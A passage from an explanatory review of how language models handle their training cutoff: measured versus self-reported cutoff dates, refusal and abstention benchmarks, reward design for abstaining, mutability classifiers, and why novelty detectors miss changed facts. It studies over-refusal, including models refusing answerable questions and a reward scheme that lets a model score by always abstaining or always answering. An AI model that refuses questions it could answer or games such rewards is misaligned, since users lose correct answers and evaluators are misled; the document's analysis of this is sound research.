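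This suggests that a model can have a later effective cutoff for new events than for changed facts. RedPajama was trained on some text written in 2023, so it may be able to answer questions about events in 2022. But if a fact changed in 2021, most of the Wikipedia text in its training data gives the old answer.

Measuring perplexity requires token probabilities, so the method only works on open models, as Pęzik and colleagues point out. The verb-tense test by van Adrichem and colleagues has the same limitation. They report an average error of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. This comparison is a little unfair, since the perplexity method is meant to find the version of Wikipedia that a model matches best. The comparison counts RedPajama's four-year gap as an error, but Cheng and colleagues had traced it to old text in the training data.

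### Declared, measured and self-reported dates

Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its cutoff and compared the reply with the date its developer had declared and with the changepoints:

| Model | Declared by the developer | Measured changepoints | Reported by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | October or November 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
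| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2023, March 2024 | September 2022 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 | December 2023 |

The declared cutoff for xAI's Grok-4 fits the measurements well, but the model's own answer is about a year too early. (The paper gives that answer as November 2023 in its text and October 2023 in a table.) GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff and two years after the date in the model's own answer.

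Of the 34 models, 20 reported a date earlier than their last changepoint and nine reported a later one. All four Llama models in the test gave the exact date that Meta declares, although their scores had dropped three to nine months before it. A model may therefore give the official date only because its developer trained it to do so or put the date in the prompt.

A model's answer can be years off because the model can't look up when its training text ended and can only give a date that its training made likely. Text from before a model's release rarely mentions that model's cutoff, but it often mentions the cutoffs of older models. Five of the tested models gave September 2021 as their cutoff, or as one of two answers. This is the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 was one of the five, but so was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose last changepoint is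 in June 2024. The web contains many ChatGPT replies that mention September 2021, and some developers train on other models' output, so these models have probably learned that date as the usual answer.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found something similar when they studied how models learn to state the current year. They used OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Before the 1-billion-parameter version was trained on example conversations, ten differently worded prompts produced an average year of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After this training, all ten produced 2023.

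The group then repeated the training with altered conversations. The model's stated year became 2223 when they added 200 to every year, and 2021 when they removed every example containing a year. These tests concern the current year, but self-reported cutoffs may well arise in the same way. If so, a developer who reuses conversations from an older model would also pass on that model's dates to the new one.

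Developers still define their cutoffs differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the two dates described earlier, both January 2026. For its four current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's overview gives June 2026 and refers readers to another page for the two separate dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives one "knowledge cutoff", 30 April 2026. A single date is harder to interpret because it could mean the end of the training data or the end of the period the model knows well.

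Two dates still don't show how a model's knowledge differs between sources. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model with a declared 2023 cutoff for tax advice, without realising that its knowledge of the tax code effectively ends in 2022.

### Refusing questions about later events

Many models are better at refusing questions about later events than at stating their cutoff. LLMLagBench's refusal rates, which include evasive replies, show this:

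| Model | Average score before the first changepoint (0 to 2) | Refused, all questions | Refused, after the last changepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.46 | 50% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.25 | 46% | 95% |
| Grok-4 | 1.67 | 18% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.11 | 14% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 | 17% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.36 | 5% | 13% |

The test makes refusing fairly easy. Its prompt invites the model to write "I don't know", which few users would do. The questions also ask for specific details of new events, and some include the date. One asks who was fatally shot outside a New York City hotel early on 4 December 2024. Unlike the question of who governs Pennsylvania, this one has no outdated answer that a model with an earlier cutoff could give. A refusal rate of 95% on this test therefore doesn't mean that the model would hesitate to name the former governor, Tom Wolf.

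A high refusal rate after the cutoff is informative only if the rate before it is much lower. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 87% of all questions, and its scores were so low throughout that PELT found no changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29% of questions about events before February 2023 and 47% of those about events from then until December 2024, most of which its training text should have covered. Grok-4 refused only 6.5% before its cutoff. Its refusals therefore distinguish known from unknown events about as well as Claude's, even though it refuses less often after the cutoff.

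The cutoff dates that models report do not seem to determine which questions they refuse. If Grok-4 relied on the date it reports, it would refuse questions about most of 2024, but its scores stayed high until November of that year. GPT-OSS-120B refused only 5.9% of questions about events before September 2023, even though that period includes two years after its reported cutoff. A more likely explanation is that models mostly refuse when no particular answer seems probable. This would explain why they also refuse some questions about events before their cutoff, as Almeida and colleagues found with TiEBe. It would also mean that a model would be unlikely to refuse when it has learned an answer that is now outdated.

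Further training can change how often a model refuses to answer. Mistral Small 3.2 answered only 15 questions about 2025, all incorrectly. PLLuM, a further-trained version of that model, got full or partial credit on about 47 of the 252 questions about events after its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues attribute these high scores to guesses and grading errors, so PLLuM's improvement over Mistral reflects a greater tendency to answer.

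### Undated questions whose answers have changed

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models notice that an undated question may have a newer answer. It combines 20 datasets, including FreshQA, that contain more than 35,000 questions a model should not answer directly, for example because information is missing or the question assumes something false.

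The group compared the versions of FreshQA from 28 October and 18 December 2024, which they chose to fall on either side of the latest cutoff among the models they tested. They expected models to abstain on questions whose reference answer had changed between the two versions and to answer the rest.

The main measure is abstention recall, the share of questions on which a model abstains out of those on which it should:

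abstention recall = correct abstentions / (correct abstentions + answers given where the model should have abstained)

A reply that gives an approximate answer still counts as an abstention if it adds a disclaimer about the model's cutoff, so "Tom Wolf, but my information may be out of date" would count. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, decides whether each reply is an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

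On FreshQA, models that answered more questions correctly tended to have lower abstention recall. On grade-school maths problems with necessary information removed, they tended to have higher abstention recall. A better model may notice that a maths problem lacks a number, but a question about a record broken last month has nothing missing from it.

Better models may do worse on FreshQA because they have learned more answers that can go out of date. A weak model that never learned who held a record might reply "I don't know". AbstentionBench counts this as a correct abstention, although the model has not recognised that the answer changed. Abstention recall on such questions therefore partly measures ignorance of the old answer.

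AbstentionBench also mislabels some questions because it uses the same two dates for every model. In the earlier notation, it checks whether a(28 October 2024) ≠ a(18 December 2024). For Llama 3.1, which has a cutoff of December 2023 according to Meta, the relevant test is whether a(December 2023) ≠ a(now). If a fact changed in March 2024 and then stayed the same until the end of the year, Llama's answer is outdated, but the benchmark labels the question as one the model should answer. If Llama warns that its answer may be old, the benchmark counts this warning as an unnecessary abstention.

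Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a series of models made by further training Llama 3.1. On questions about outdated information, this training lowered abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. However, some abstentions that the benchmark counted as mistakes may have been justified, because the answer had changed between Llama's cutoff and October 2024.

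### Training models to abstain

Developers train reasoning models to work through problems step by step, usually by rewarding correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were based on. Across all the datasets, average abstention recall was 66% for Llama 3.3 70B and 46% for its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill. It was 71% for Qwen2.5 32B and 43% for its reasoning version, s1.1. The average drop was 24 percentage points.

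The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for clear, checkable answers encourage this. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, so not all reasoning models abstain this rarely. A system prompt that described when to abstain increased recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. These averages cover many kinds of question, so the drop for outdated facts alone may be larger or smaller.

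The problem persists in newer open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1. All of them abstained less accurately than people did, and the gap between their accuracy at answering and at abstaining was larger than in the corresponding models without reasoning training. They usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway.

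The group therefore trained four small models with a reward that penalises a model for continuing to reason after it has worked out whether the question lacks necessary information. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. But outdated questions made up only a small part of the data, and it is unclear whether the method helps with them, because a question like "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" contains everything needed to answer it.

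#### Temporal questions with a passage

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain specifically on questions about time. They used TimeQA, a dataset in which each question comes with a passage that may not contain the answer. In one example, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre as the spouse of the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The correct response was "No Answer", because she was not married then.

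The group first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on worked examples of reasoning by a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the rewards were:

- **Correct abstention:** 1 point for "No Answer" when the question has no answer.
- **Correct answer:** up to 2 points, 1 for an exact match and up to 1 for overlap with the reference wording.
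- **Wrong decision:** 0 points for answering a question that has no answer, or for abstaining on one that does.

The trained model gave exactly the right response to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for the much larger GPT-4o. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning improved abstention on the easier questions but worsened it on the harder ones, where the model answered more of the questions it should have refused.

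When 12.4% of the training questions had no answer, as in the original data, the model rarely abstained. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, it abstained every time.

The rewards help explain both outcomes. Suppose a model cannot tell which questions have answers. Let u be the share without an answer, and p the share of the other questions that the model would answer correctly. Always abstaining earns u points per question on average. Always answering earns 2p(1 − u), if partial credit is ignored. Abstaining is therefore the better strategy when

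p < u / (2(1 − u))

With u = 12.4%, this threshold is only about 7%, so even a poor model scores higher by always answering than by always abstaining. With u = 50%, the threshold is 50%, so a model that gets fewer than half of the answerable questions right scores higher by always abstaining. Partial credit somewhat favors answering, but a model can still easily earn points by always answering or always abstaining, without learning to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

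The training also transferred badly to SQuAD, a reading test without a focus on time. The original model correctly abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, but after reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it did so on only 11. Unnecessary abstentions also fell, from 1,047 to 4, because the model now answered nearly every question.

Recognising an outdated answer should be harder than the TimeQA task, where a model can compare the years in the question with the dates in the passage it is given. If someone asks who governs Pennsylvania and supplies no passage, the model has nothing that mentions an election held after its training cutoff.

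### The cost of over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines questions it could have answered correctly. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that this can happen when a model misidentifies its own cutoff.

One simple safeguard is to have a model refuse every question about events after its cutoff, but how well this works depends on which cutoff date it uses. If Grok-4 used its self-reported cutoff, it would refuse questions about roughly a year of events on which it averaged 1.67 out of 2. If GPT-OSS-120B used its declared cutoff, it would answer questions about the ten months after September 2023, on which it averaged 0.19. Using a measured cutoff would avoid most of both problems.

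A model can't use its cutoff date alone to decide whether to answer an undated question, because the question gives no year to compare it with. Refusing every question about facts that might have changed would usually withhold more correct answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model knew the right answers to 100 such questions at its cutoff, and 10 of those answers have since changed. Refusing all 100 questions would avoid 10 outdated answers but withhold 90 that are still correct.

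Answering with a warning is more useful, since the user still gets the 90 correct answers. But if the model attaches the same warning to all 100 answers, the user can't tell which 10 to check.

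## Knowing that an answer can change

A warning that an answer may be out of date would be more useful if the model gave it only for kinds of facts that can change. A model could learn which kinds these are from its training text. For example, the text names dozens of governors of Pennsylvania and uses words like "former" and "term", which is plenty of evidence that the office changes hands, although the model can't learn from it whether that has happened since the cutoff.

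### Mutable and changed

Taken literally, almost any fact can change, so a usable definition of mutability needs a time limit. Let K be a kind of fact, such as who governs an American state, and let H be a period, such as ten years. In the earlier notation:

- K is **mutable** if a(t + H) ≠ a(t) for more than a small share of the facts in K, at typical times t.
- A particular fact has **changed** for a model with cutoff c if a(c) ≠ a(now).

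A model can use history from before its cutoff to estimate how likely an answer is to change. Whether the answer has changed by now depends on events that the training text can't describe. If Josh Shapiro had lost the 2026 election, a model trained before it would still have the same weights, and any score computed from only the weights and the question would also be the same. Such a score can therefore reflect how likely a change was, but not whether it happened.

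Researchers use different time limits when they classify facts as settled or changing. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduces EverGreenQA, a dataset for studying whether answers change over time. Its annotators mostly treated a fact as settled if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years. In FreshQA, the dividing line between evergreen and slow-changing facts is several years.

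A long reign is hard for any such rule to handle. Elizabeth II was the British monarch from February 1952 to September 2022, so by 1990 the answer to "Who is the British monarch?" had been the same for 38 years. The answer could still change, as it had with earlier kings and queens, but a detector that flagged every fact that could change would have raised a false alarm about it for seventy years.

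Training text often gives the date of an election that could change an answer, and sometimes it shows that a change is certain. Pennsylvania does not allow a governor a third consecutive term, so text from before September 2022 implied that Tom Wolf would leave office in January 2023. A model that knew today's date could in principle work out that Wolf was no longer governor without knowing who succeeded him. Shapiro, however, could run again in 2026, so the election schedule showed only when the answer might change.

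Capital cities cause the opposite problem, because they seem permanent but can change. *Shared Doubt* (2026) uses a language model to remove time-sensitive questions from a dataset, and its instructions give the capital of Argentina as an example of a question that is not time-sensitive. That is a sensible default, although Argentina passed a law in 1987 to move its capital to Viedma and never carried out the move. Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to Astana in 1997, renamed the city Nur-Sultan in 2019 and restored the old name in September 2022. A model whose training data ended that summer may well give the outdated answer "Nur-Sultan", and a filter that treats capitals as permanent would not remove the question.

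### MuLan

Early evidence that models distinguish mutable facts from others comes from Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MULAN*. They took 35 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and collected about 47,000 pairs of a subject and a relation. The relations fall into three groups:

- **One fixed answer** (12 relations), such as a person's place of birth.
- **Several fixed answers** (10 relations), such as the countries that border Chile.
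- **Mutable** (13 relations), such as the head coach of a team.

The second group is a control. A model's training text links Gianluigi Buffon to both Juventus and Paris Saint-Germain, much as it links Chile to both Argentina and Peru. If a model were less confident about Buffon's club only because it had seen several answers, it should be just as unsure about Chile's neighbours.

The group tested six models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and defined confidence as the probability of the first token of the answer. All six were least confident on mutable facts. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated the test and added Google's newer Gemma 3 models. The first two rows below are from the original study and the rest are from the repetition:

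| Model | One fixed answer | Several fixed answers | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The largest Gemma model had almost the same confidence on mutable facts as on facts with several fixed answers, so most of its drop in confidence may have nothing to do with time. The chat version of Llama 2 still had very high confidence on mutable facts, averaging 0.79.

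The models may also have been less confident about mutable facts just because they knew less about them. These facts concerned more obscure subjects, with Wikipedia pages in 65 languages on average, compared with 87 for facts with one fixed answer. Llama 2's answers scored 93% for which continent a place is on but under 3% for heads of government. The scores measure word overlap with any answer that Wikidata lists, past or present, so Toni Nadal, Carlos Moyá and Francisco Roig are all accepted as Rafael Nadal's coach. *MULAN* therefore tests whether models treat mutable facts differently, not whether their answers are current.

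#### What the probe found

Fierro and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell mutable facts from fixed ones. Each probe received a model's activations at the last token of a statement, such as one naming a team and its coach. They trained the probes on a few relations, including head coach and place of birth, and tested them on relations not used in training. Accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.89, depending on the model and which group of fixed facts the probe had to separate from the mutable ones.

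The wording of a statement could give away its type, so the group trained a simple classifier that saw only which words each sentence template contained. It scored 0.64 at telling mutable facts from facts with one fixed answer, and 0.60 at telling them from facts with several. Differences in how well known the subjects were did not explain the results either. In one band of similarly obscure subjects, the probes were about 85% to 95% accurate, while labelling every fact as mutable would have been only 46% accurate.

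The type of answer is harder to rule out as an explanation. Seven of the 13 mutable relations have people as answers, such as coaches and chairs, while most of the relations with one fixed answer have places, languages or religions. The probes received the whole statement, including the answer, but the control classifier received only the template. A probe that only distinguished people's names from place names could therefore have done fairly well. The models probably do represent something about mutability, since other evidence below also suggests this, but these accuracies may overstate how clearly they do.

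The labels are also debatable. *MULAN* counts a company's headquarters as fixed, although Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021. Pletenev and colleagues raise a similar objection about sister cities, which towns can add or drop.

#### When the definition changes

Another dataset, *DYNAMICQA* (2024), estimates how changeable a fact is from the number of times people have edited it on Wikipedia. When Dey and colleagues ran the confidence test on this dataset, the result reversed, and all four models were slightly more confident about changeable facts than about static ones.

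The most likely reason is how the dataset defines a changing fact. Of the 2,495 facts that it labels as changing over time, 1,369 have an edit count of two, while static facts have a count of one. A second edit may only correct a spelling. Some of the questions ask who directed a film, and the answer rarely changes after the film's release. Results about mutability are therefore hard to compare between datasets unless the datasets define mutability in the same way.

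### EverGreenQA

*MULAN* builds its questions from templates, while EverGreenQA starts from questions that people asked an AI chat assistant. Trained linguists labelled these questions as mutable or evergreen. Most were mutable, so Pletenev and colleagues added 1,449 that GPT-4.1 generated. The dataset has 4,757 questions, each in seven languages, with 1,270 set aside for testing.

The linguists labelled "How old is Mike Tyson?" as mutable and "What is the total area of Europe?" as evergreen. Answering a mutable question doesn't always require new information. For example, anyone who knows Tyson's date of birth and today's date can work out his age.

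The group gave 12 language models ten labelled examples and asked them to classify the test questions. They measured performance with weighted F1. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is correct when it assigns that label) and recall (the share of questions truly in that category that the model labels correctly). Weighted F1 averages the two labels' F1 scores, weighting each by how common the label is. A perfect classifier scores 1, and the paper's random baseline scores 0.64.

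| Classifier | Weighted F1, average of seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 (small trained classifier) | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 |
| Phi-3 medium 128k | 0.37 |
| Classifier trained on *MULAN*'s labels | 0.34 |

EG-E5 is a small multilingual text model that the group trained on the other EverGreenQA questions. It probably benefits from having learned the same linguists' habits, so its lead over Llama 3.1 70B may not mean that it better understands which answers can change. More surprisingly, the classifier trained on *MULAN*'s labels did far worse than the random baseline, which again suggests that the two datasets use different definitions of a fact that can change.

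Many of EG-E5's errors concern superlatives. It labelled "What is the biggest star in the sky?" as evergreen and "What is the oldest currency?" as mutable, the reverse of the linguists' labels. It also treated the number of books Stephen King has written as settled. That would be right for a dead author, so the correct label depends on whether King is alive, which can change after a cutoff. Overall, EG-E5 wrongly labelled evergreen questions as mutable twice as often as it made the opposite mistake.

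Finer distinctions are harder for models. *How often do Answers Change?* asked six models to choose among its 12 classes, from an hour to never. The best, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for 52% of questions and the right class or a neighbouring one for 79%.

#### Models can label questions better than their confidence shows

Pletenev and colleagues also checked whether models are less certain when answering mutable questions. Using 200 mutable and 200 evergreen questions, they measured perplexity and mean token entropy, which averages how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Across 11 models, these measures had correlations of 0.17 to 0.35 with the human labels. Even at the top of that range, uncertainty accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the labels.

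Llama 3.1 70B was the best of the 12 language models at labelling, when asked, whether a question's answer could change, but its uncertainty correlated with the labels at only about 0.2. It could correctly label an answer as one that might change and still give that answer with much the same confidence as any other.

The group entered the same 400 questions into ChatGPT, using the web version of GPT-4o, and recorded when it searched the web. Its decisions to search correlated at 0.66 or more with both the human labels and EG-E5's predictions, but at no more than 0.36 with any uncertainty measure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the uncertainty measures, because they came from other models rather than GPT-4o.

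A newer test suggests that part of this behaviour depends on wording. In October 2026, Pathirage and Srijomkwan gave five commercial models 200 questions about the news of 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge (*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*). GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched the web for at least 90% of the news questions and for 2 of the 200 general ones. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions, and often replied that it lacked the information instead of looking it up.

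But 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent" or "latest", while only one of the general questions did. The study's main score is the average number of points per question. A model gains a point when it searches and answers correctly, and loses one when it fails to search, unless it gets the answer right for a sound reason. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with such a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the 83 without one. Some of that drop may come from searches that found nothing useful, since a search earns a point only if the answer is correct.

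These were mostly new-event questions about details, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on a given day. The study therefore doesn't show how often the models would search when asked an undated changed-fact question.

### Does the label help predict errors?

If mutable questions are riskier, knowing which questions are mutable should help predict which answers are wrong. Pletenev and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. They trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct, using one of five uncertainty measures either alone or with EG-E5's estimate of whether the question was evergreen. They also tested that estimate alone.

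The paper concludes that the label consistently helps, because the best result involved it in 16 of 18 comparisons (six datasets and three measures of performance). The AUROC figures are much less encouraging. Averaged over the five uncertainty measures, they come to:

| Dataset | Mutable questions | Label alone | Uncertainty alone | Uncertainty and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 18% | 0.50 | 0.596 | 0.576 |
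| MuSiQue | 17% | 0.50 | 0.612 | 0.594 |
| SQuAD | 12% | 0.52 | 0.586 | 0.644 |
| HotpotQA | 10% | 0.51 | 0.660 | 0.666 |
| TriviaQA | 6% | 0.47 | 0.696 | 0.694 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.592 | 0.602 |

Adding the label raised AUROC in 17 of the 30 combinations of dataset and uncertainty measure, lowered it in 7 and left it unchanged in 6. The average gain was less than 0.01, all of it from SQuAD. Average performance got slightly worse on the two datasets with the most mutable questions, where the label should have helped most.

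The paper's strongest evidence for the label is that, used alone, it had the highest area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on four datasets, but these figures look wrong. An uninformative score should have an AUPRC about equal to the share of positive cases. Llama 3.1 answered about 17% of the SQuAD questions correctly, so that would be about 0.17 if correct answers are the positive cases and 0.83 if wrong ones are. The methods with the highest AUROC on SQuAD, 0.70, have an AUPRC of only 0.12, while the label alone has an AUROC of 0.52 and the highest AUPRC, 0.20. The AUPRC calculation may have used the scores in reverse, which would make an uninformative score look better than a good one.

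An AUROC near 0.5 for the label alone is what simple arithmetic predicts. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 answered 34.4% of the mutable questions and 39.9% of the evergreen ones correctly. With 18% of the questions mutable, about 19.3% of its wrong answers and 15.9% of its right answers were to mutable questions. For a yes-or-no label, this gives

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.193 − 0.159) / 2 ≈ 0.52

Most of the model's errors came from missing knowledge on evergreen questions, so the test provides little evidence about outdated answers. Expired reference answers in Natural Questions and TriviaQA also add noise.

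### Why a perfect label would not be enough

If a classifier labelled every question correctly, a system could skip checking the answers to evergreen questions for changes. A mutable label still wouldn't show whether the answer had expired. EG-E5 takes only the question as input, so it gives "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" the same score whether the answer comes from a model with a 2022 cutoff, since when the governor has changed, or from one with a 2024 cutoff, since when the governor hasn't.

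Most mutable facts stay the same for some time. Jiang and colleagues found that about three or four in ten of the time-sensitive labels they checked had expired, so a system that treated every mutable answer as outdated would have been wrong about most of them.

The limit of knowing that an answer can change is clearest in the questions that Elbadry and colleagues collected, which are all about mutable facts. A perfect mutability classifier would give them all the same label, so it would score exactly 0.5 at finding the facts that had changed.

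## Why novelty detectors pass questions that look familiar

A novelty detector flags questions that differ too much from the training data, so unlike a mutability classifier, it doesn't depend on people's judgements about which answers can change. It catches some questions about events after the training cutoff, mainly those containing names that weren't in the training data. But "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" is as familiar today as it was when Tom Wolf held the office, so a novelty detector doesn't flag it.

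### How the detectors score a prompt

Let h(x) be the embedding that a model computes for a prompt x. The **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far h(x) lies from the centre of a set of known texts, taking into account how widely those texts spread in each direction:

MD(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding of the known texts, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The formula gives the squared distance, which ranks prompts in the same order as the distance itself. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula takes the squared difference from the average in each coordinate, divides it by that coordinate's variance and adds up the results.

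Ideally, the known texts would be the model's entire training data. But Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that this data is extremely large and usually not public, so researchers work with a much smaller sample.

A detector can measure a text's distance to the centre of the nearest class of known texts, or to one overall centre if the known texts have no class labels. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) describes both versions for text classifiers. Questions to a chatbot don't come with classes, so the detector has to use the single centre. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that this suits text generation poorly because the embeddings form several clusters, while the formula assumes one. A prompt that falls between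 the clusters can be close to the overall centre without resembling any known text.

The **relative Mahalanobis distance** subtracts the distance to a second, broader set of texts:

RMD(x) = MD(x) − MD₀(x)

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced the relative Mahalanobis distance because the plain distance often misses unfamiliar inputs whose content is similar to the training data. The relative distance subtracts a background distance, MD₀, from the plain distance. For language models, MD₀ can measure how far a prompt is from general web text, using that text's centre and covariance. Subtracting it reduces the influence of features that would make a prompt unusual anywhere on the web.

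The **nearest-neighbour distance** in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) makes no assumption about the shape of the data. The method first rescales every embedding to length 1, so that z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖. It then measures the distance from the prompt to the k-th closest stored embedding, z₍ₖ₎:

rₖ(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

A large distance marks the prompt as unfamiliar. If the stored texts include the same question at least k times, the distance is 0.

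**Prompt perplexity** uses word probabilities instead of distances. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the user's prompt. Cheng and colleagues used perplexity to date a model's copy of Wikipedia.

A prompt of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a perplexity of 2. If the last token is instead an unfamiliar name with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 9.5. In a twenty-token prompt, the same name would raise it only to about 2.7, because the formula averages over all the tokens.

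### A worked example in two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, which don't have simple meanings. Suppose instead that there are only two, and that the first reflects a question's wording and the second its subject. The reference set contains four texts, with embeddings (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The text at (2, 1) is "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?", from a web page written in 2016.

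The centre of these four texts is (0, 0). The first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. For a prompt with embedding (h₁, h₂), this gives

MD = h₁²/4 + h₂²/1

Suppose the broader background set is also centred on (0, 0) but has a variance of 4 in both coordinates, so MD₀ = h₁²/4 + h₂²/4. The table shows the results for three prompts. The last column uses k = 1 and omits the rescaling.

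| Prompt | Embedding | MD | MD₀ | RMD | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the governor of Pennsylvania? | (2, 1) | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The same question, oddly worded | (6, 1) | 10 | 9.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| When did Anthropic release Claude Fable 5.1? | (0, 3) | 9 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 2.83 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the oddly worded question as the most unfamiliar. The relative distance corrects this because wording varies equally in both sets, so its effect cancels out. It gives by far the highest score to the question about Claude Fable 5.1, which is correct for a model with a 2022 cutoff.

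The ordinary governor question has the lowest score on every measure, though its oddly worded version ties with it on one. The same model would answer "Tom Wolf". A detector using the plain distance might catch the oddly worded version, but only because of the wording, so it would also flag an oddly worded question about Pennsylvania's capital, which hasn't changed.

### The same question before and after a change

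Nothing in these formulas depends on when someone asks the question. A short argument turns this into an exact limit on what a novelty detector can do with undated questions:

1. The score depends only on the prompt and on quantities that stay fixed after the detector's construction: the model's weights, μ, Σ and the stored embeddings.
2. People ask the same undated question, in the same words, before and after its answer changes.
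3. The model's answer is current before the change and outdated after it.

It follows that the current answer and the outdated answer come with the same score. Suppose a test contains n such questions and includes each of them twice, once from before the change and once from after it. The outdated group and the current group then have identical lists of scores. With ties counting as half, as is usual,

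AUROC = P(outdated score > current score) + ½ × P(outdated score = current score)

Suppose three questions score 1, 2 and 4, and each has the same score in its outdated and current cases. There are nine ways to pair an outdated case with a current one. The outdated case scores higher in three pairs, lower in three, and the same in three. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (3 + 1.5)/9 = 0.5. The AUROC is 0.5 for any number of questions, because swapping the questions in a pair where the outdated case scores higher gives a pair where it scores lower.

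Changing the threshold doesn't help. A detector that flags 10% of the current answers in this test also flags exactly 10% of the outdated ones. A larger model or a better embedding would change the scores, but each question would still have the same score in both groups.

The AUROC of exactly 0.5 assumes that people ask each question equally often before and after the change. If an election leads more people to ask about the governor, that question makes up a larger part of the outdated group, and the AUROC over all questions can move slightly above or below 0.5, though it stays at 0.5 for each question alone.

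Someone could also refit the detector on newer text, which would make the first premise false, but this would probably make little difference. Web pages from 2026 contain the governor question in the same words as pages from 2016. The name that follows it differs, but a detector that scores only the question doesn't use the name.

### Unfamiliar questions and changed answers

The argument shows that a changed fact isn't the kind of change that novelty detectors measure. Let p(x, y) be the probability that question x occurs with correct answer y. It splits into two parts:

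p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

p(x) describes which questions people ask, and p(y | x) describes which answers are correct for a given question. When Josh Shapiro took office, p(y | x) changed for the question of who governs Pennsylvania, while p(x) stayed much the same. Statisticians often call this concept drift. A novelty detector estimates whether x is rare.

Research on out-of-distribution text has mostly dealt with changes other than new answers to old questions. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) divide these changes into semantic shifts, which introduce new categories, and non-semantic shifts, which change the domain or style. They mention that a language model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date, but their concern is that new tasks may appear afterwards. They don't discuss old questions whose answers change.

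A similar division comes from Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, who separated a text's semantic features, which determine its correct label, from its background features, which don't. In a review, words like "best" are semantic, while "movie" or "book" is background. They compared two detectors on 14 pairs of datasets. One used the perplexity of GPT-2, an early language model, and the other used the confidence of a text classifier. Some of the AUROCs were:

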